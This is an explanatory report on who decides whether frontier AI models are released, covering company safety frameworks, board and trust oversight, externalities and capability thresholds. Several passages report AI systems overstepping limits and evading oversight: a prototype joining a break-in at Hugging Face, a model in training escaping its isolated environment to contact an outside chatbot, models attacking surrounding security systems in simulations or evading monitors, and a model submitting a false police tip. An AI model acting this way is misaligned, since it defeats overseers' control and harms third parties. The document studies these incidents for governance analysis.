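# Who decides when a frontier AI model is released, and whose costs they count

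## What a release decision is and who bears its costs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Releasing it means making it available outside the company that built it. That company, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, usually decides whether to release the model, to whom, when, and with what safeguards, although governments have begun to intervene.

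A release decision has effects well beyond the company. A model that is good at finding security flaws in software can help a hospital's technicians fix them, or help a criminal exploit them first. Either way, the hospital had no part in the decision. Do the people who decide consider the possible effects on the hospital, or mainly those on their own company's income and reputation?

### The options, and which of them a company can undo

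In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a release decision as a choice about whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. They expect developers to reassess the risk after each new safeguard.

Nearly every frontier model is first used internally, by the company's own staff and systems. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Some models are not released at all. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best public models (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release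 stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Internal models can still affect people outside the company. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that a research prototype it never meant to release had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

A company can give access to a model only to chosen customers, which is a limited release, or to anyone who accepts the terms, which is a general release. In a general release, people typically use the model through a chat application or an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. In both kinds of release, the company can keep the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, on servers it controls. It can then watch for misuse, change the safeguards for every user at once, close an account, or switch the model off.

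Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and anyone with the necessary hardware can run them privately and retrain them to remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats publication as irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot make people install a corrected version. The hardware requirements still limit who can use some models. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended running them on at least 64 specialised chips, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of when companies should publish weights.

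Companies can also move through these options in order. In a staged release, a company widens access step by step, with each step depending on the results of the last, so a timetable alone doesn't qualify. Commey records that the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 came out 264 days after its announcement in 2019, while Moonshot made Kimi K3 available to users on its own servers immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Judging how far either release was staged in this sense would require evidence about what each company learned in the interval and whether a bad result could have stopped the next step.

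That leaves delay and withdrawal. A company can easily reverse a delay by releasing the model later, but it can't recover the lost time. Customers may have gone to a competitor, and people defending computer networks may have gone without a tool they needed. Withdrawal works only while the company still controls access, and even then it stops only future use. It can't undo an attack already carried out with the model's help, and a rival may already have trained its own model on the outputs.

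A developer that waits can still publish a model's weights later, but it can't recall them once they are published, which is an argument for caution. The strength of that argument depends on what people lose during the wait, and the people who lose from waiting are different from those who lose from a release.

### Who gains and who loses

The company gains revenue from a release, and often other benefits. Commey lists user dependence, usage data and control over the products that others build on a hosted model. Investors share in the gains, but a failure can also hurt them through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments or lost trust among business customers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*.

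Users gain when a model is worth more to them than they pay for it, and they lose when it fails them. They have at least chosen to use it, unlike third parties, who are people or organisations affected by a model they neither develop nor use. Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026, as ABC News recalled in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The police and anyone the tip pointed to were third parties, as are the victims of fake intimate images. When a release makes hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and firms do not fully account for them when deciding on release and access, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Third parties can also gain, as a patient does when technicians use a model to fix the hospital's systems.

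Future users are people who will later use or depend on a model or its successors but have no say in today's decision. They are easy to leave out because they have nothing to complain about yet. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) emphasizes that what a company does internally now shapes which systems the public gets and when, because companies increasingly use today's models to build the next ones. Future users would benefit from getting a better successor sooner, but a hidden fault passed from one model to the next would harm them. Delaney and colleagues warn that such faults could compound and be difficult to detect.

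Finally, competition complicates release decisions. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. One that publishes its model's weights can undercut a competitor that charges for a similar model. A company may also withhold a model that speeds up AI research simply because releasing it would help competitors.

### External cost

In economics, an externality is an effect of a transaction on people outside it. An external cost here is harm to others that the developer does not pay for. Two invented examples show how such costs can distort a release decision. Their figures can be read as millions of dollars.

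In the first example, releasing a model would bring the company a profit of 100 before any compensation. Users would gain 60 beyond what they pay. Outsiders would lose 200, perhaps because criminals use the model to break into their systems, and the company would pay them 10 in compensation.

In the second case, the company's profit is only 20 before compensation, but users and outsiders together gain 150 because the model is cheap and helps many people protect themselves. Some outsiders lose 80, and this time the company would have to pay 30 in compensation.

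| | Example 1 (invented) | Example 2 (invented) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Profit before compensation | +100 | +20 |
| Compensation the company pays | −10 | −30 |
| Company's result | +90 | −10 |
| Gains to users and outsiders | +60 | +150 |
| Harm to outsiders | −200 | −80 |
| Compensation outsiders receive | +10 | +30 |
| Society's result, company included | −40 | +90 |

Compensation moves money from the company to the outsiders, so it doesn't change society's overall result, but it can change what the company does. In the first example, a company that looks only at its own result releases the model, and society is 40 worse off. In the second, the same company holds the model back to avoid a loss of 10, and society misses out on a gain of 90. A company that counts only its own costs can therefore release too much or too little.

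In general, if P is profit, C is compensation, G is other people's gains and H is the harm, the company's result is P − C and society's is P + G − H. Society's result minus the company's is G − (H − C), or other people's gains minus the uncompensated harm. That difference is −130 in the first example and +100 in the second.

Making the company pay for all the harm would work in the first example but make the second worse. In the first, a bill of 200 would turn the profit into a loss of 100, so the company would hold the model back. In the second, the company would pay 80 and end up with a loss of 60, giving it an even stronger reason to withhold a model that people would gain from. Full liability makes the company count the harm it would otherwise ignore, but not the benefits it cannot charge for.

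In Commey's formula, a self-interested laboratory chooses the release policy that maximises π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the expected harm over time (with later harm counting for less) and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. In the invented examples, χ would be 5 per cent and 37.5 per cent. A planner acting for society would count all of the harm, the benefits to everybody, and a separate one-off cost for copies that nobody can recall.

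On Commey's account, a company may publish weights too readily because doing so spreads its technical standard or lowers the value of a competitor's product, while third parties bear the harm from misuse. A company may also restrict a model too much, because restriction protects subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) gives a formal proof that firms restrict access more than is best for society, since they ignore what users lose through higher prices and what others lose when knowledge stops spreading. But the proof depends on a condition that dangerous models may not meet, because restriction also prevents harmful spillovers, and if those are large enough the conclusion reverses. So theory alone doesn't establish which way companies err, and the answer may differ from model to model.

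In practice, χ is hard to measure and probably well below one for the worst outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users share responsibility. Companies can also pay only a limited amount. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the loss from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

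Sums of this kind compare a release with no release, so they exclude harm that other available models would cause anyway, which is the idea behind marginal risk. A release can also have a positive total and still be unjust. In the second example, some outsiders lose 80 and get 30 back, so they end up 50 worse off from a release that benefits other people.

### Why motives are hard to read

A company that delays a model and cites safety may be protecting the public, itself or both, because harm to outsiders can return to the company as lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the more insurers, courts, disclosure rules and damage to reputation make a company pay for unchecked risks, the more it will spend on checking, even if it cares only about profit. Such a company would still test its models and would sometimes refuse to release one.

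Holding back a model can also benefit the company commercially. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, TPI Media Group published an observation that awe of the company's technology was also good for its business ahead of a likely share sale. That is a reason to doubt the company's motive, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because people can do a sensible thing for more than one reason.

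Company documents don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 90 pages to risks, including catastrophic ones, which it describes in a passage quoted by ABC News as scenarios that could harm "our reputation and brand, business". Every company that sells shares to the public has to write a prospectus, and its purpose is to warn investors about risks to their money. One would expect this wording from a selfish company or a conscientious one, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic sees a catastrophe mainly as a branding problem.

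### Four tests

Better evidence comes from situations in which a company's own interest and other people's interests pull apart. Four questions help to find them.

A company's caution is difficult to explain as public relations if nobody would have blamed it for going ahead. Internal use is a natural place to look for such caution, because it lacks the public scrutiny that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* credits with prompting companies to fix visible problems after a release. But Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about external releases, and that some researchers suspect the formal controls may be largely absent. A company's own account of its restraint is therefore weak evidence unless something backs it up, such as an audit or a certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that these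 are informative to outsiders because they are hard to fake.

One test of a release decision is whether the company counts harms that bring no publicity. A large cyberattack makes the news, but a person wrongly profiled by an AI system may never find out why a bank or an employer turned them down, and a small loss spread over a million people may have no identifiable victim. Forgone benefits get even less attention, since people rarely campaign for a model they have never used. The company's reasoning should include a harm or benefit of this sort, with some sign that it changed the decision.

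The people who decide whether to release a model may have a financial stake in the decision, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an attempt to limit this problem. A trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' company holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other stockholder matters and no economic rights. Whether a decider has a financial stake depends on everything they own, not just the share that carries the vote. Someone other than the trust or the board may also make the decision on a given model. Commercial pressure can affect people without shares too. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points to the company's admission that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may outpace its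 safety measures.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. It must consider those people, but this duty does not give them a say in its decisions. The voting rights on the prospectus's cover go to the trust, the founders, employees and stockholders. Users who dislike a decision can at least switch to another supplier, but third parties do not have that option because they are not customers.

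## Company rules: who can approve, delay or stop a release

Before a company releases a frontier model, testers report what it can do, a more senior group reviews their findings, someone with authority decides, and a board or committee may check the decision. Companies set out much of this in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It matters a lot to third parties whether the process includes someone who can refuse a release and who neither answers to the company's management nor depends on its profits.

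### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres approval on the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from the company's models that also gives the company's reasons for proceeding. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy.

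The chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect most of the board, only after making that determination. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

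The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The argument is that AI systems like Anthropic's are creating a high level of risk, but competitors' models would create much of that risk anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes approval by both bodies as necessary when a decision rests partly on such an argument. The wording of version 3.4 is narrower. Partial reliance obliges Anthropic to add an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to get the risk regulated, but doesn't require the two bodies' explicit approval.

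The extra check makes sense there because a company can nearly always point to a competitor. But the officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so one of the two people whose authority the exception limits may also decide whether it applies. If the chief executive and the officer conclude that the benefits alone justify a large risk, regardless of competitors, the exception doesn't apply and the decision stays with them.

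The timing of Risk Reports also limits what the board sees. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, not with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The officer approves "relevant" release decisions, but neither the board nor the Trust has a regular vote on individual models.

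Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). The Trust's greatest power comes from outside the policy. If the trustees thought the management reckless, they could replace a majority of the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That could change later decisions, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

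Employees are a further check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. At least one board member can receive complaints about the officer.

Anthropic can also rewrite these rules. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the whole arrangement depends on trust because Anthropic can change the contents at any time, though the post also lists the veto points among the most important commitments. Anthropic responds that the policy has to develop as the company learns, and that it publishes and explains each change. Most of the revisions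 after February were small, and the April one strengthened the Trust.

### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* adopted in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can advise releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can accept or reject that advice. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the decision.

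A tester can therefore convince the whole Advisory Group of a danger and still not stop a release. This is defensible, because specialists in one kind of danger may be poorly placed to weigh it against a model's benefits. But it means the first person or body able to overrule the leadership is a committee of part-time directors.

Building models and checking them have also become less separate. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, July 2026) reports that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. That executive may find it easier to get flaws fixed early, but can now also settle disputes between researchers and safety staff that might previously have had to go higher.

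OpenAI has added to its 2025 framework without replacing it. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations under Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) described the 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the 2025 framework, mainly because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach the framework's highest level of hacking ability. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

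Only some of the promises in these overlapping documents have legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of how OpenAI restructured itself, notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The campaign treats OpenAI's newer legal document as the framework this rule covers, but the Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient is in the older one. If the campaign is right, OpenAI could bypass the group on that question without risking a fine. The older framework also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's present power to halt a release.

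The most recent description of the chain is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists its three stages as research in an isolated environment, internal use by staff, and external release. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers the safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

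Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests replay records of earlier coding work inside the company. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests, and for its most advanced models it uses automated attacks to check the safeguards. Outside testers also examine the most capable models, and staff review the alerts a model triggered during internal use. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or cancel the release.

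This is better than a chain that begins only when a launch is near, because a model can do damage during internal use. The Advisory Group's role is less definite. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the Advisory Group *may* examine the decision at each stage. That does not commit the group to reviewing every model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Moonshot

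*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had policies with capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold determines when someone has to act, but outsiders also need to know who is responsible for acting.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 came closest to specifying who decides. Once a model had reached a threshold, it could go on general release only if a corporate governance body accepted the argument that it was safe. The company listed internal councils that could review its plans, but did not name an individual with the final say. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a "leadership team" could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta did not identify the team's members.

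xAI relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as METR observed. A benchmark can supply a passing score, but a person still has to choose the benchmark and decide what to do about a bad result. In its policy of August 2025, xAI provided for "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers and named nobody who gives final approval.

METR found eleven companies whose policies cover the security of model weights, and none of them is Chinese. Its comparison therefore does not show who approves releases at Moonshot, the Chinese company that published the weights of Kimi K3. This gap is unfortunate because nobody can take back published weights.

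| Company | Who reviews the findings | Who decides | Who else must agree, or can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal specialists and other staff, usually with some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must agree if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
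| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal councils | A corporate governance body; no individual named | Not named |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A "leadership team"; members not named | Not named |
| xAI (2025) | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not named | Not named |
| Moonshot | Not named | Not named | Not named |

### What the law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but their directors work under different rules when safety is at stake. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' interests against those of the public and the people affected, but the law doesn't set how much weight each gets. Directors could comply by holding back a profitable model to protect outsiders, or by releasing it because they honestly thought the gains were worth the harm.

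Listing the shares made this duty easier for investors to enforce. Under Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and they normally need 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its systems to an AI-assisted attack couldn't bring such a case unless it held enough stock, alone or together with investors who joined the suit. The court would also defer to directors who had made an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

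OpenAI's rule comes from its restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit had controlled the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to become a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain lists the main ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

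On paper, this protects outsiders better than a duty to balance. In the first invented example above, directors would have to leave the company's profit out of the decision and ask whether the release was good for everyone. But they could still consider revenue as a means to that end. A director might sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors, that staying ahead takes money, and that the money depends on releasing the model this month.

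Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, so it is unclear which decisions the rule covers. The launch date of a powerful model could be a safety decision or a commercial one, and the rule excludes stockholders' interests only from safety decisions.

### The two delays

The agreements also gave the Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, the power to require safeguards and halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also testified that nobody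 had pushed back.

This is fairly good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports. Kolter was testifying in court, and OpenAI had not used the delays to advertise its caution, so they seem hard to explain as public relations.

But Kolter's testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why, so it is hard to judge how important the delays were. They could have been two days spent waiting for a test result or two months spent fixing a dangerous flaw. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee never asked for anything that would cost the company much.

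### Staff and independence

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. The committee can refuse a release, but without its own staff, it would have to rely largely on the company for information about the models and might not know what evidence to ask for.

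The restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. How much the company has provided is not public. Asked at the same trial whether the Foundation had safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that research and safety are the company's job, while the Foundation's is to make grants. A supervisor can work without its own laboratory, but it needs people who can tell when a laboratory's results are incomplete.

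The critics also complain that most of the Foundation's directors sit on the company board they supervise. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not. The agreements required a second by late October. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second when he joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, still only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not on the company's board.

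The appointment did give the committee a member with serious doubts about the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wrote that the committee's other members, the board and the leadership were taking the problem seriously, and he asked the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

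OpenAI has responded to the wider criticism mainly by changing its practices. It put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, paused some training, and introduced the reviews between stages. These changes address the complaint that its safeguards were weak, but outsiders can't learn from them whether the committee has its own staff or what its contract with OpenAI allows it to do.

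### Who has money at stake

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside organisation that reviews a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individuals who do the review or anyone above them in their organisation. The policy sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, although they make the release decision and the reviewers only comment on it.

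The trustees' lack of a financial stake is a real protection, but only in the cases that need their approval.

Not For Private Gain reported that six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman has investments in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

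These ties don't all encourage reckless release, since a customer of OpenAI wants its products soon but also has reason to fear a faulty one. But nobody on the list is in the position of a third party. OpenAI can still say that most of its directors are independent, because Altman is the only one who works for the company and the agreements let the company's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director.

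Even the Foundation has money at stake. It held 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain put the value at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The money is for charity and doesn't enrich the directors, but a refusal that lowered OpenAI's value would also shrink the Foundation's budget for curing diseases, and a director could care a lot about that. The mission-only rule should reduce this pressure, because it requires the company's directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's.

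### Whether any outsider has a veto

The Trust's vote at Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside veto. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to release, the chief executive can't go ahead without the trustees, who don't run the company or profit from it. OpenAI's committee has broader power because it can halt a release for any safety reason. But it is only partly an outside body, since most members of the board it belongs to also direct the company.

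The attorneys general meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. None of the commitments that Not For Private Gain lists gives them a vote on whether a model is released.

Outside assessors can't stop a release either. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that their access at OpenAI appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved. Their criticism might embarrass the company into changing course, but the company doesn't have to wait for it before releasing the model.

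None of the approval chains described here includes a representative for users or third parties. Their interests count only when a director, trustee or executive chooses to raise them or has a legal duty to do so.

### Between the rule and the decision

Companies don't always follow their own procedures, and much of what is known about the lapses comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that others were not designed to measure a safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk from each lapse to be minimal. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it was assessing its own breaches. Under its current policy, a third party will check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the main procedures,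 but not whether its decisions were good.

The power to stop something also does little good if people use it late. In August 2026, OpenAI set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert of the most serious class is false. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, staff missed the deadline by more than an hour and a half.

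In the Hugging Face case, the important choices seem to have been made well below the board. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June and advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to the company's account, quoted in Not For Private Gain. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee can halt a release, but only if someone recognises a problem and reports it.

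That depends on staff believing that they can report bad news safely. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and the Advisory Group. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, staff may be slow to tell the people who can stop a release about reasons to stop it.

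## Safety frameworks: which harms count and how much risk is accepted

Before anyone tests a model, the company chooses which dangers its safety framework will cover and sets a capability threshold for each. The people who approve a release look for those dangers, so a harm without a threshold can't delay a release under the framework.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background, and the help is measured against what that person could have done with the tools available in 2021.

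OpenAI first measures what a model can do, using a version that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it if the safeguards failed. Automated tests come first, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask for more, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

If the group concludes that the model has reached High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights from theft and have safeguards against misuse ready before release. Staff list the ways a malicious user could cause the harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how well those safeguards have to work. For example, the model might refuse dangerous requests, while a monitor catches any it fails to refuse. The group then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and advises the leadership, which decides.

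In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability level for biology, OpenAI set out plans to strengthen its safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the product as High and applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice create a biological threat.

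The upper threshold, Critical, is for abilities that create a new kind of threat. In hacking, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company applied this threshold to the model it released as GPT-6 Astra.

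Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

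The company then needed safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI also ran simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of them and Astra in none. Monitors can also stop Astra mid-task.

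Some risk remained. Astra itself did not refuse 8.5 per cent of the requests in the first test, though other filters might have caught them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, but at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced hacking work.

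Neither example includes a figure for acceptable risk. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose a release carried a one in a thousand chance each year of an attack that would kill 5,000 people. Two careful reviewers could both follow the framework and still disagree about whether that was acceptable. A numerical limit would have its own problems, because the probabilities are mostly guesses. But without one, even an outsider who knew the exact residual risk couldn't tell whether OpenAI should have stopped the release.

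### Which harms have a threshold

Most thresholds concern a few ways a model could contribute to a disaster. The table uses the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but all three companies have since published newer versions.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | AI speeding up AI research | AI escaping human control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
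| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study | No |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| Meta (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI (August 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

GovAI notes that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. Cyber operations had been an ability under assessment, never a formal category.

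OpenAI publishes its reasons for including or excluding a harm. A harm gets a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons to a list for further study, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

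These criteria focus on irreversible disasters, which is sensible for a process that can stop a release. They also exclude most slow or scattered harm, however large the total. Job losses build up over years and a government can partly compensate for them, so they would probably fail the last criterion. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to measure and affects people one at a time.

Other company policies cover some of what the frameworks leave out:

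- **Emotional dependence.** OpenAI studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models.
- **Sexual images of real people.** OpenAI's usage policies forbid intimate content made without the subject's consent.
- **Job loss.** Anthropic refers concerns outside its framework to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Research can inform a decision, but it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release.
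- **Unequal access.** OpenAI has promised to make the benefits of AI broadly accessible. It also acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. No threshold applies to the people who lose access.
- **Future users.** Anthropic's framework covers the danger that a model might secretly interfere with the training of its successors. It has no threshold for what future users lose when a useful successor arrives late.

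A usage policy mostly sets rules for customers. The company can close the account of someone who makes a fake intimate image, but the policy doesn't set a limit on how many such images a model can be capable of producing before the company must withhold it. Safety tests outside the framework are more closely tied to the release decision. For Astra, OpenAI reported results on fraud, violent requests and protections for users under 18. Poor results could have led it to delay the launch, but the framework didn't require that.

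### How large a catastrophe has to be

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

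An attack on a group of hospitals that killed 20 people and destroyed $300 million of equipment would fall below this law's threshold for a catastrophe. Ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each wouldn't count either, because the total of $2 billion wouldn't come from one incident. If a chatbot's advice contributed to 60 suicides over a year, those wouldn't count because they would also be separate incidents, and none would involve the listed kinds of conduct. Other laws may apply to all these cases.

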